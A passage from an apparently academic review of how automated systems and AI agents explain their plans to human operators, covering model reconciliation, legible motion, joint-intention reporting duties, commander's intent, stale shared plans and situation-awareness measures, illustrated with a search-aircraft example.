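They explicitly make two larger assumptions: that the system has a copy of the operator's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the operator can find the best plan in any model as reliably as the software can. They note that in practice a system would have to learn the operator's model. They also note that a system allowed to offer corrections it has recorded as false could make nearly any plan look good. The rule against invented facts prevents this, but it still allows true explanations that leave things out, as with the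 detour.

Alternatively, the operator's questions can reveal what they believe. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user asks why the system did one thing and not another, and the software treats the question as an extra constraint on the problem. If asked "Why not the coast?", it would plan a flight along the coast and show that it takes 45 minutes. The software doesn't need to estimate the operator's beliefs, and its answer includes the comparison the operator cares about. But the operator has to notice something odd before they can ask. The Air Inter crew thought their descent was normal, so they had no question about it.

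### How people give and use these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with people in a follow-up subtitled *An Empirical Study*. In a search-and-rescue mission in a damaged building, the robot had an up-to-date map, while its commander outside had a map from before the disaster, which did not show which paths rubble had blocked.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each saw both maps and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers asked 12 of them to show that each route was correct and the best available, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce minimally complete explanations, but these participants did so because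 the instructions told them to be brief. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group may have given full lists because the lists were short and nobody was in a hurry. Participants were also surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words, some of which compared the route with a particular alternative or added up the costs.

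In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route and had to judge whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

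This is encouraging, but the experiment's conditions favoured the method. The researchers gave each participant the outdated map, so the software had an exact copy of the "belief" it had to correct. Participants had nothing else to do, and only the map could be wrong. The researchers also had no comparison group that judged the same routes without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations improved participants' judgement.

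One result counts against the assumption that operators plan as well as the software. In some rounds the robot took a route that was already best on the participant's own map, so there was nothing to correct. Participants still paid for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route by eye. Under the formal definition, an operator who has all the facts needs no message, but such an operator can still fail to see that a plan is the best one.

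### Changing the behaviour so that it needs no explanation

The robot's routes in those rounds were examples of explicable planning, in which the system picks a plan that makes sense to the operator as they are. It looks for a plan that works in its own model and whose cost is close to the best in the operator's:

C(π, H) ≈ Cmin(H)

Explicable plans are less efficient. In the second experiment, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed two or three corrections to explain. The explicable plans needed none, but their average cost was 16, almost three times as high. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Participants still asked for explanations of the compromise plans about as often as they did for the robot's best plans, because both kinds of route looked wrong on their maps and one surprising turn was enough to make them ask.

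An explicable plan can also leave a wrong belief uncorrected. If the aircraft flew along the coast to match the operator's expectations, it would take 45 minutes instead of 38. The operator would see nothing odd in the route and still expect the aircraft to arrive after 25 minutes. Sometimes no explicable plan exists, for example when the operator's preferred corridor is full of rubble.

Legible motion works on a smaller scale. The operator doesn't yet know what the robot is about to do, so the robot moves in a way that makes its goal obvious early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished this from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. The two can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two objects that stand close together, the predictable path is a straight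 line, but an observer can't tell which object it is heading for during the first half of the reach. If the arm swings out to the right first, its path is longer, but the observer can tell sooner which object it is reaching for.

The legibility of a path ξ is the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's true goal G, averaged over the movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

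The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments. It can be the time remaining, T − t, where T is the duration of the whole movement. Suppose an observer guesses the goal at three moments with weights of 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the observer gives the true goal probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the score is (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.60. On the curved path, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and the score is 0.81.

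The robot needs a way to predict those probabilities. In their longer account of the method, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) assume that observers expect efficient movement. For each possible goal, the robot calculates how much effort its path so far would have wasted if that were the goal. The goal's probability falls exponentially as the wasted effort grows. Swinging to the right is an inefficient way to reach for the left-hand object, so it almost rules that object out.

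Dragan and Srinivasa tested both kinds of motion on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person. Some viewers had to stop the video once they knew the goal, and they scored higher for early correct answers. They averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, a small effect given how much viewers varied. With HERB, the path meant to be predictable matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, all five described different movements. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

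A second experiment with a moving dot also found that exaggerating the curve helped viewers up to a moderate level, after which wider curves brought no further gain. In a follow-up, the widest curve left people less confident than a moderate one and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one. They call this limit a trust region because the model of the observer no longer holds outside it.

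Within those limits, legible motion can help someone who works beside a robot. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found signs that it makes physical collaboration more fluent. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to robots that help carry out a user's goal and have none of their own. The robot's motion shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is in that inference. A user could correct a wrong guess before the robot acts on it, without either side sending a message.

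AI agents can make much less use of legible motion, mainly because nobody is watching them move. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) restates the original definition of legible motion as motion that communicates a goal to an observer who knows the robot's trajectory. The nearest thing an AI agent has to a trajectory is its trace, the full record of its steps, tool calls and comments. An agent can open files and run commands faster than a person can read them, and its operator may look only when it has finished. The legibility formula gives most weight to early clues, which are of little use to an operator who looks only at the end.

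People also lack a shared idea of what an efficient path through a software task looks like. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2018 that task plans are harder to make understandable than movements, because a simple rule such as staying close to the shortest path covers much of what people expect from motion. Even that rule failed with HERB's arm. No comparable rule exists for fixing a bug across forty files, so an extra step that signalled the agent's goal to one operator could look like a mistake to another. Explicable planning works somewhat better for software tasks. An agent can save a copy of a table before changing it because its operator would expect that, though this takes some time and storage. But if the operator needs to know which table the agent is about to change, the agent can name it in one line before it starts.

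## The case for agreeing on intentions first and reporting departures

When an AI agent names a table before changing it, its operator can check the change against the stated intention. The third view of reporting extends this to whole missions. Once the operator and the system have agreed on a plan, the operator can predict most of what the system does, so the system only has to report departures from the plan. To report selectively, the system has to estimate what the operator believes. A joint briefing gives it a better starting point for that estimate, because the operator helped make the plan.

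The philosopher Michael Bratman gave one of the best-known accounts of shared intention. In his 1992 work on shared cooperative activity, two people who paint a house together each have to intend that they paint it together, and their plans have to mesh. The plans don't mesh if one means to paint the whole house red and the other blue. Plans that mesh can still leave a lot unsettled, such as who buys the brushes. Each painter also responds to what the other is doing and will help if the other gets stuck. Bratman builds this account from ordinary intentions and beliefs about one another, and he thinks people can cooperate without making an agreement or taking on an obligation.

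This makes the account easy to apply to machines, since nobody has to decide whether an autopilot can make a promise. But it gives an operator no firm rule about when the machine must send a message. Suppose one painter hears that a developer is about to demolish the house, and goes home without telling the other. Bratman can agree that a considerate painter would phone first, but on his account sharing an intention does not in itself oblige the painter to do so.

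### Why a joint commitment creates a duty to report

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) includes a duty to report in its definition of joint intention. In its example, two cars drive in convoy, with one driver leading the other until the follower knows the way home. Suppose that each driver intends only to do their own part, and each knows that the other does too. A leader who realizes they have forgotten where the follower lives has no reason to go on leading, and may speed away. A follower who recognizes the road may pull over to enjoy the view. Even considerate drivers can misread each other. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

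To rule this out, Levesque and colleagues start with one person's commitment. A person has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when three things are true:

- They believe that p has not yet come true.
- They want it to come true.
- They go on wanting it until they believe that p has come true, that it never will, or that q no longer holds.

Extending this definition to two partners by replacing each belief with a mutual belief fails as soon as one partner learns something alone. A mutual belief is one that both partners hold, that both believe they both hold, and so on without end. The extended definition requires both partners to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible, but a leader who privately finds out that it is impossible has to drop it.

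Levesque and colleagues therefore weakened what partners may assume about each other. A partner has a weak goal p in any of these states:

- They don't believe that p has come true, and they want it to.
- They believe that p has come true, and they want this to become a mutual belief.
- They believe that p never will come true, and they want that to become a mutual belief.

Two partners have a joint persistent goal to achieve p if they mutually believe that p has not yet come true and that both want it to, and if they continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal. They are released when they mutually believe that p has come true, that it never will, or that the condition q no longer holds.

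The duty to report follows from this definition. Suppose the search aircraft and its operator have the joint goal of finding a target, and the aircraft's only camera fails at minute 70. The aircraft can no longer be in the first state, because in this theory a rational agent doesn't pursue what it believes to be impossible. It isn't in the second, because it hasn't found a target. But it must keep the weak goal in some form until both partners know the outcome, which leaves only the third state. The aircraft must therefore have the goal of letting the operator know that the search has failed, and keep that goal until the operator knows. The proof works the same way for success, and in both cases it assumes that the partner who made the discovery doesn't revise that belief.

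The rule is slightly different when the reason for a goal lapses, as when a fishing boat has already picked up the people the aircraft is looking for. The 1990 definition has no weak-goal state for a goal that has become pointless, but it releases the partners only when they mutually believe that the reason has gone. A partner who learns this alone stays committed until the other knows too, so in practice they have to pass it on. Later versions of the theory add pointless goals to the definition. In the fishing boat example, the operator is more likely to learn of the rescue, and has the same duty to report it as the aircraft.

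This lets each partner take silence to mean that the plan still holds. The leader of a proper convoy can assume that the follower is still behind, because the follower would have signalled otherwise. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts the convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate their movements but are not a team. Levesque and colleagues also suggest that the duty explains why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver, since the contractor must be able to show the client that the work is done.

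The duty to report applies only when the shared goal has been completed or has become impossible or pointless. A headwind that delays the search by twenty minutes meets none of these conditions, so under the theory, the aircraft could stay silent. If the partners had agreed to start searching by minute 70, the same headwind would make that goal impossible, and the aircraft would have to report it as soon as it knew. What counts as a departure therefore depends on how much the partners agreed on beforehand. A vague agreement produces few reports, and the operator can easily mistake the lack of reports for good news.

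Levesque and colleagues also assume that the partners can always reach the right mutual belief eventually, which isn't possible while an aircraft is beyond radio range. In a footnote, they point to a way around this by letting the reason q include an expiry date. An operator and an aircraft could agree that if they have no contact by minute 150, the search ends and the aircraft flies home. Both would then know the search was over without exchanging a message.

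Mutual belief is hard to reach even when the radio mostly works. If the aircraft reports the camera failure and the operator acknowledges it, the operator doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. The aircraft can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it doesn't know whether that message arrived, and no number of further messages removes the uncertainty. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) showed by example that partners can act jointly without mutual belief, and proposed two weaker conditions. One of them, action-stamped common belief, ties what each partner believes to the moment when that partner acts. They also showed that this condition is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, so an imperfect link doesn't rule out a shared intention.

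### Dividing up the plan and pricing the messages

A joint persistent goal defines when a commitment ends but specifies little about the work before then. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed that work in 1996 with SharedPlans, a theory of how groups plan and act together. Levesque and colleagues had criticized an earlier version, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, for allowing a partner to abandon the goal privately.

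In the 1996 theory, partners agree on a recipe, a set of steps that together achieve the goal. One partner or subgroup intends to do each step. The others intend that the step succeed, which commits them to stay out of the way and help where they can, but they don't need to know how to do it. The plan can be partial, with the partners filling in steps as they go. This fits supervision well, because the operator of the search aircraft doesn't have to know how it chooses its search pattern, and the two can leave the route home open until they know whether there is a target. Reporting changes because someone now depends on each step. A delay in transit matters because the search comes next, even though the overall goal is still within reach.

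Neither theory counts the cost of talking. Applied literally, joint intentions theory has partners establish mutual belief however much time or attention it takes. In 1997 Milind Tambe tackled this with STEAM, a program for teams of software agents that draws on both theories. An agent in STEAM weighs the cost of a message against the cost of staying silent. In its simplest form, the rule is to send the message when

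p × M > C

Here p is the probability that the partner doesn't already know and won't find out in time, M is the harm the resulting miscoordination would do, and C is the burden of the message.

Suppose that interrupting the operator with a message is as bad as delaying a rescue team by one minute, and that there is a 30 per cent chance the operator does not know about a delay. If a twenty-minute delay would keep the team waiting for twenty minutes, the expected loss from staying silent is 0.3 × 20, or six minutes, so the aircraft should report it. For a two-minute delay the expected loss is 0.6 of a minute, so the aircraft should stay silent. Under the same rule, the aircraft would report the three-minute slip past the rescue team's deadline that a fixed five-minute threshold missed. If missing the deadline sets the team back forty minutes, the expected loss from staying silent is twelve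 minutes.

But somebody has to supply the three numbers, and p is again an estimate of what the operator believes. Tambe tested STEAM with teams of software agents in three settings, including simulated helicopter missions and simulated soccer. Unlike those agents, a human operator can get tired of messages or learn to ignore them, so C would be harder to set and would probably rise during the mission.

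### What partners need besides a plan

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, with David Woods and others, set out what a machine must do to count as a team player. The partners first need a basic agreement to work together and put some effort into staying coordinated. They also need common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that each can take for granted in the other. Each must also be able to predict and redirect the other. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper by Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), treats these demands as long-standing challenges that AI agents have brought into new settings.

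Coactive Design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, starts from interdependence. The designer looks for the points where one partner's work depends on the other's, then checks three requirements at each. Observability means a partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state. Predictability means a partner can rely on the other's actions when planning their own, and directability means each can change what the other does.

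In the search mission, the rescue team's departure depends on when the search begins. An agreed plan makes that time predictable, at least until the wind changes. The aircraft still has to measure its progress and report any delay, because the operator can't observe the wind through the plan. To order a higher speed, the operator also needs a working command link and enough notice to use it. A warning doesn't help an operator who has no way to act on it. A team can therefore rely on short reports only if the designer has provided a predictable plan, a way to detect and report delays, and a way for the operator to respond.

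### Getting the operator's intent into the machine

At Strasbourg the autopilot could not report a departure from the briefed slope because nobody had given it the briefing. An agreement with a machine must be in a form the machine can use. One such form is the playbook, which Miller and others adapted from team sports for automation, and which is the basis for the plays in IMPACT. The name of a play stands for a goal, a division of work and the usual next steps. Because both sides already have this plan, the operator can call it with a single word and add only the details that matter this time.

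Playbooks follow from a broader argument about delegation. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save operators any mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. What they delegated should determine what the machine reports. An operator who asked for a search needs to hear about what affects the search. However, plays have a fixed vocabulary, and often no play exists for the situations that most need discussion.

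Army orders include a short statement of intent, which gives the operation's purpose, key tasks and conditions for success, so that subordinates can change the method when unforeseen events block it. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reviewed this practice as a model for robots. Commanders don't find such statements easy to write. In one collection of 97, they ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many did not follow the army's guidance on content and structure.

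Holder also describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues on what to put in the statement of intent. Some participants received a statement that prescribed specific actions, and others received one that listed priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Those given priorities agreed more about what the commander wanted and adapted better when circumstances changed. This makes sense, because priorities still help people choose an alternative when a prescribed action is blocked.

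In the search aircraft example, stating a priority in advance shortens the report. Suppose the operator says before take-off that a full hour of searching matters more than an early start. When the headwind comes, the aircraft holds its normal airspeed to save fuel, as the operator can predict. If the operator had only told it to arrive at minute 60, it might have sped up and cut the search short, or slowed down and left the operator wondering why.

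Operators also have unspoken preferences about how to do a job. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a US Air Force dissertation, found that earlier research had focused on what operators want done and paid little attention to how they want it done. Schneider represented the "how" as a ranked set of quality goals plus a list of constraints. In a study with operators of simulated remotely piloted aircraft, Schneider designed events in each trial to change the operators' rankings, and an algorithm tried to estimate those rankings from data about the situation. The algorithm's accuracy was acceptable by Schneider's rule-of-thumb thresholds, which is enough to show that the approach is feasible.

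A machine that adjusts to an estimated intention can depart from the plan its operator remembers. For example, the aircraft might infer that speed now matters more than coverage and shorten its search. The operator may have wanted this change, but they still need to be told about it.

### Moving the explanation to before and after the mission

Miller calls this approach to timing displaced transparency. Operators need to understand a system's aims, reasons and expected behaviour, but much of this information is available long before the system acts. They can learn it in training, planning and briefings, while they have time to think. A debriefing can cover the rest, including why the system made an unexpected choice. The system then has much less to explain during the mission, when the operator is busiest or the radio link may be down.

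Miller illustrates this with a flight like the search mission. At minute 45, the plan covers all three SAT levels without a message: the aircraft is in transit, its purpose is to search, and it should start searching at minute 60.

Suppose that the operator and aircraft have also agreed to give a full search priority over an early start, and that the aircraft will report any delay of more than ten minutes. This is what remains to be said:

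| Situation | What the operator can work out from the agreement | What the aircraft sends |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 45, on schedule | It is three-quarters of the way there and will start searching at minute 60 | Nothing |
| Minute 45, strong headwind | It is holding normal airspeed to save fuel, and will still search for an hour | "Headwind. Search starts minute 80, range 75 to 90." |
| Minute 95, target in view | It will stay to monitor the target after minute 120 | "Target found," with a position |
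| Minute 125, contact returns after a radio failure | It found a target during the search | "Monitoring." |
| Minute 140, fuel leak while monitoring | Roughly where it is, how far it has to fly home, and that nobody will be watching the target | "Fuel leak. Leaving target." |

The headwind message has nine words, while the full report at all three SAT levels had 53. The extra words described the current task, the choice of airspeed and the length of the search, which the agreement already covers. The fuel leak makes the rest of the plan impossible, but the operator still knows from the plan what the aircraft will no longer do.

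The briefing covers most of what the reports leave out, so the saving depends on how often the operator can reuse it. A long briefing for one short flight may take more attention than it saves. When twenty drones fly the same kind of search, a single briefing replaces explanations that would otherwise come from each of them, and the operator receives it when not also watching the drones.

Miller accepts that knowledge from a plan can be wrong, and that an operator who receives no further communication won't notice when it is. A debriefing also comes too late to stop a bad decision. It helps with the next mission, so it does little for an operator who will never use that system again.

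*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could work in a system that defends against small drones. It divides the operator's contact with the system into training, a briefing before each mission, the mission and a review afterwards. The existing software ranked possible responses to an incoming drone but didn't explain why a response was unavailable. Under some conditions it could also act without asking, which confused operators who didn't know what those conditions were.

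That confusion is a good reason to explain earlier. An operator who first learns the conditions for automatic action when the system takes one has very little time to absorb them. Barber and colleagues propose teaching the system's purpose and design in training, then using the briefing to cover how it will approach the task and how the surroundings affect it. During the mission, operators could turn the amount of explanation up or down. The paper describes how to build this displaced transparency and outlines an experiment to measure the benefit of spreading explanations across the phases, but does not establish how well it works.

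The more general design framework in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) leads to similar advice. It classifies messages about intent by their content, the time span of the task they concern, and the sense that receives them. The content categories follow the three levels of situation awareness. The time span can be operational (the next action), tactical (a short sequence of actions) or strategic (the overall aim). For the search aircraft, these might be a left turn, the order in which it covers the area, and the reason for searching there.

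Li and colleagues recommend explaining reasons and future plans while people are planning or uncertain, then giving brief cues about the current state during execution, especially when time is short. They also advise against mixing time spans in one cue. An operator who hears about a turn and a new mission in the same sentence may miss the new mission. People who know a task well can infer a lot from a small cue, while newcomers need the reasons spelled out. The framework is conceptual, and the paper's three scenarios show how a designer might apply it but don't test whether operators do better.

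### What human teams show

Much of the evidence that shared plans allow shorter messages comes from teams of people. Miller cites research by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty to argue that teams that perform well, especially in high-stakes work, often communicate less, and less explicitly, than teams whose members are less used to each other. A surgeon, for example, can hold out a hand and receive the right instrument without asking. Such teams have usually trained together, so each member can predict what the others will do and need.

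Good teams may talk less because they already understand one another. If so, telling a poor team to talk less would make it worse. An autonomous system that copies the short messages of an expert crew, without the training behind them, gives its operator very little information.

The evidence on debriefing is stronger because it includes comparisons with control groups. In a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants in total, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefing improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent on average. The effect size was d = .67, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical debriefed participant did better than about three-quarters of the control group. The 25 per cent may refer to this difference of 25 percentile points from the middle of the control group.

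That is a substantial benefit, but it concerns people who discussed their work with each other. They could ask questions, admit mistakes and change how they worked next time. An autopilot that prints a list of its decisions does none of this, and an operator who learns from the list still can't be sure that the autopilot will change its behaviour. Discussion can also lead a team to agree on the wrong thing. Miller mentions groupthink and teams coming to treat departures from safe practice as normal.

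Holder describes a less encouraging field experiment from 2000, in which Lawrence Shattuck tested whether army officers understood their commanders' intent. Battalion commanders wrote orders, which their company commanders used to write their own. The company commanders then received two reports of unexpected changes. In the first, events meant the company could no longer carry out its task, but the larger aim was still achievable. In the second, the company had finished early and easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged whether each response matched their intent.

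Only 17 of the 32 responses matched the commander's intention, and six of those matched it poorly, so about a third of all the responses were good matches. The officers were trained and shared a doctrine and a language, yet some pairs disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant. How long two officers had worked together made no significant difference. The sample was small, but the study covered the situation that matters most to the plan-first view, in which the plan no longer fits and the subordinate has to act on the intention behind it. If the intention reached the subordinate intact only about half the time, it isn't safe to assume that a machine with the same written statement and much less background knowledge has understood it.

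A partial remedy is to test the agreement before relying on it. During the briefing, the operator could give the aircraft a few invented problems, such as a blocked route or an early finish, and see what it proposes. A wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding while it was still easy to correct.

### Plans that go stale

A plan that was sound when agreed can also go out of date. This is a weakness of the plan-first view, because the system compares its behaviour with the plan. If it follows an outdated plan exactly, it has no departure to report. The operator may take its silence to mean that all is well, when it means only that the system is following the plan.

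*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives an example from air defence. Under new tactics, operators should ignore aircraft that are not heading towards friendly forces. The software agent still follows the old doctrine, which calls for a visual check whenever an interception is possible, so it sends a fighter to look at an aircraft that the operator wants to ignore. Both are correctly following the procedure they know, but they conflict because only the operator received the new tactics.

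Orders can be ambiguous too. In the same scenario, the operator might send the fighter on patrol because they know another unit has already targeted the hostile aircraft. An agent that sees only the patrol order could conclude that the aircraft isn't hostile after all. Wray and colleagues rate weak initial common ground as one of the two main challenges for such teams. The other is that people and machines perceive situations very differently. They propose that the agent keep a model of what it believes, what its teammate probably believes and what the two share. So an agreed plan reduces the need to estimate the operator's beliefs but doesn't remove it.

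Lindley and colleagues study the same problem in office and research work, where projects run for months and people join and leave. They use the term "coordination continuity" for the ability to keep a workable basis for joint action as the work changes. They argue that a written goal can stay the same while its meaning for the work changes, and that an AI agent reading the file has no easy way to notice. They developed this argument from three cases, all from 2026.

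The first was a small scientific team that worked with large biological datasets. The researchers followed four members from March to June through interviews and observed working sessions. The team kept a shared store of notes, definitions and specifications for people and agents to use. Before an analysis, an agent asked them structured questions one at a time, and once three people gave three different answers to the same question. Finding a disagreement this way takes little effort and happens before it reaches the code. But the specification left out much of the discussion that settled such disagreements. When one member passed agent-written work to another, the recipient often got the result without the reasons for it.

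The second case was a machine-learning research team, with seven members taking part. The team set objectives each quarter, planned its work in two-week blocks and met weekly. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while understanding its priorities or criteria for success differently. Because nobody had disagreed openly, they didn't notice these differences until the next meeting. According to the team, AI agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

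In the third case, the Microsoft researchers examined their own working environment, which they call the Assembly. It stored goals and specifications as text files, along with transcripts of 186 meetings. Agents looked at the goals and specifications first. The team kept changing its mind in meetings and while working on drafts, but often didn't update those files. As a result, an agent might work from an old goal even though the correction was in a transcript.

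In joint intentions theory, both partners have a duty to report, so the people in the Assembly were obliged to tell their agents when a goal changed. But they had no obvious moment to do so, because opinions shift gradually and people may not notice that they have abandoned a goal until they see an agent still pursuing it. The theory doesn't cover this case, since its duty to report applies only once a partner knows that the goal is pointless.

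AI agents are also poor at drawing this out of people. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others that found language models do less than people to check that the other party has understood, and seem to presume that common ground exists. Writing more down doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Lindley and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Gloaguen and others, in which giving agents files of background context raised the cost of running them and didn't generally make them more successful.

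Lindley and colleagues propose tracking the status of a goal or plan as well as its content. A goal may be current or historical, later work may have upheld or replaced it, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. The partners build a common basis, act on it until their understandings diverge, and then rebuild it. Constant rebuilding would take up the attention that a shared plan is supposed to save, so Lindley and colleagues reserve it for what they call consequential moments, when nobody is sure whether a goal still holds and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work.

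The search aircraft has such a moment at minute 120, when it either stays with a target or leaves the area. Before leaving, it could ask the operator whether the original search area is still the right one. The question is useful even if the aircraft has followed the plan, because the operator may have heard of a new sighting and not thought to pass it on. If the aircraft asked every ten minutes, the operator would soon start answering yes without thinking.

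Lindley and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested the framework by applying it to new work and seeing whether coordination improves. They developed it from the three cases, so the cases can't also confirm it. Two cases involved small teams, the third came from the researchers' own workplace, and they used AI tools to help with the analysis. All three concerned office and research work with software agents, so the results may not carry over to aircraft. The cases show that written agreements go out of date in ordinary work without anyone noticing, but they can't show how often this happens or whether tracking a goal's status would prevent it.

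The advice on handovers is the easiest to apply elsewhere. Suppose a new operator takes over the search aircraft at minute 100. The next message, "Monitoring," would have been enough for the operator who helped plan the flight. The new operator wasn't at the briefing, so they need to know the goal, the priorities, the reporting threshold and the reasons behind them before a one-word report is useful to them.

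## How to measure whether the operator's understanding matches the system

An operator who takes over the search aircraft at minute 100 may read "Monitoring" and say that they understand. To check, a researcher has to compare the operator's beliefs with another source, such as the aircraft's own record, though that record can also be wrong.

A researcher who measures only whether the operator agrees with the system will miss errors that they share. Suppose three people are in the search area, but the aircraft's camera misses one under some trees, so the aircraft reports two. If the operator believes the report, their count will match the aircraft's and the report will score perfectly on agreement, even though the rescue team will leave someone behind.

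The researcher therefore needs three comparisons. Comparing the operator with the system shows whether the message got across. Comparing the operator with the world shows whether the operator knows enough to decide well, and comparing the system with the world shows whether the message deserved belief. With three targets on the ground, the counts can combine in five ways:

| Aircraft's count | Operator's count | Do they agree? | Who is right? |
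|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | 2 | No | Aircraft |
| 2 | 3 | No | Operator |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Neither |
| 2 | 4 | No | Neither |

A score based on agreement is the same whether the operator and the system both correctly count three targets or both wrongly count two. It falls if the operator looks at the camera images and finds the missing target, because the two counts then differ.

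If the aircraft has counted two targets but there are really three, the best-informed operator knows both facts. A researcher can identify this operator only by asking separately how many targets the aircraft has counted and how many there are.

Research on human teams makes a similar distinction. Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, define accuracy as how closely fighter pilots' collective knowledge matches the real world, and similarity as how closely the pilots' knowledge matches one another's. Pilots with low accuracy may all be wrong in the same way or each in a different way. If the Commission was right about what the crew believed at Strasbourg, both pilots wrongly thought the descent was normal. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*,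 concluded that awareness scores that don't account for error may overestimate performance.

The "world" in these comparisons includes the system's own actions. If the aircraft reports that it will search for an hour but turns for home after forty minutes, an operator who expected the full hour had an expectation that matched the report but not what the aircraft did.

It also matters when an operator learns something. Two operators may both know at minute 79 that the search will start late, but the one who learned it at minute 45 had time to send a backup. *From "Knowing What" to "Knowing When"* argues that researchers should measure what teammates know, when they become aware of it, and how long they stay aware of it.

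### Stopping the task to ask questions

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, counts 38 instruments for measuring situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) calls for testers of new equipment to agree on standard measures soon, because automation and AI will make an operator's awareness harder to measure.

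The instrument with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed to go with her three levels. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the displays and asks about the situation. The researcher then marks the answers against the simulator's records. At minute 45 of the search flight, with the headwind blowing, the questions might be:

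- What is the aircraft doing now? (perceiving)
- Why is it flying at this speed? (understanding)
- When will the search start? (projecting)

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, good questions concern only what matters to the operator's task, are clear and free of opinion, and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. A question's wording can also give away information. For example, asking "Why is the aircraft late?" would tell an operator that it is late.

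In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 written questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each. They had to turn to the right to answer, so that they couldn't see the flight displays. Each participant's score was the total number of correct answers. This loses information, because a pilot who reads every dial but can't predict anything may get the same score as one who misses a few readings but predicts well. The freezes also came after each part of the flight test, so participants might have learned to expect them.

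SAGAT's results depend on how it is used. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley of 152 studies in which researchers had reason to expect a difference in awareness, for instance between two displays. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of them, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that froze the task, analysed the answers by level or by question, and tested enough people.

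These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Endsley invented SAGAT and also wrote the reviews that supply the evidence for its validity, although many other researchers did the studies. A SAGAT score also depends on the quality of its questions, which somebody has to choose by judgement, and published studies may use better questions than practitioners write for themselves.

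SAGAT is mostly used in simulators because a real aircraft can't be frozen in flight. Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether the freezes harmed performance or raised workload, and none found that they did. It is less clear whether the questions change awareness itself. An operator who was just asked how much fuel is left may watch the fuel gauge more closely afterwards.

The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the researcher times the answer. A fast, correct answer counts as awareness because an operator who knows exactly where to find a number doesn't need to memorise it.

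SPAM can work where a freeze would be dangerous, but it detected the expected difference in only 64 per cent of studies. It also harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for these effects. Operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so researchers learn least about the moments when awareness is most likely to fail. This is a serious weakness in a study of short reports, which are meant for those moments.

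### What ratings can and can't show

It is much cheaper to ask operators how aware they felt. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does this after the task. In its short form, operators use a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

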